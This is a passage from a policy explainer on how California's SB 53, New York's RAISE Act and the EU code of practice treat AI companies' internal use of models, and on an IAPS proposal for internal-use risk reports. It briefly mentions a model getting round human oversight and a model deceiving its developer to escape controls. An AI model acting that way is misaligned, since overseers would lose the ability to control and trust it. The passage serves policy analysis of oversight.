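California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific of the new rules on internal use. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house.

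The company must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. The public can't demand to see these summaries under the state's records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows California's approach closely, including on internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

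The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. The report describes the versions of the model that the company sells or uses internally, and how their safeguards and risks differ. That should include any helpful-only version the company uses. The code also lists security measures against insiders, such as background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights of an unreleased model.

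These rules would have had a limited effect on the three cases. Under California's SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls can count without an injury, but this does not cover every harmful act by a model. The contractors took no weights and hurt nobody, and AISI's agents attacked outsiders without causing known harm. SB 53 therefore probably did not require Anthropic to report any of the three cases as a critical incident. The EU's background checks would not have covered most of the 50,000 contractors either, because they could use the models but had no access to the weights.

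The duty to summarise internal risks comes closer, but it covers only risks the company has assessed. In February 2026 Anthropic did not know that its filters were off on the feedback platforms and had not considered those platforms a risk, so an honest summary from that month would have left them out. An independent audit is more likely to find problems the company has missed. An Illinois law passed in 2026 will require large developers to have one every year from 2028.

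### The proposal for internal-use reports

The laws give little detail on what a report on internal use should contain. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose a common format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. Their guide covers both AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who misuse them. For each threat, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity.

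An insider's means are what the model can help them do, and opportunity depends on who has access and whether anyone would notice misuse. A company can measure means fairly well by testing the model without its filters, and opportunity by counting accounts and checking logs. Motive is harder to measure, because staff and contractors who pass screening may later develop a grudge or take a bribe.

The format would have raised useful questions about the contractors. Anthropic built the filters because it knew that its models might give significant help with biological weapons. In a section on opportunity, the writer would have had to state how many people could use the models without those filters and who had vetted those people. Checking the accounts might have revealed the 50,000 contractors, whom a writer relying on memory would have missed because they were not among the staff who were supposed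 to have the setting.

Because IAPS wants the details about insiders to go mainly to regulators, outsiders would depend on the regulator to read the report closely and ask how the company got its figures. To test those figures, the regulator could ask for the results of one day's trial messages, sent through every route to the model, and compare those results with what the company says it filters and records.
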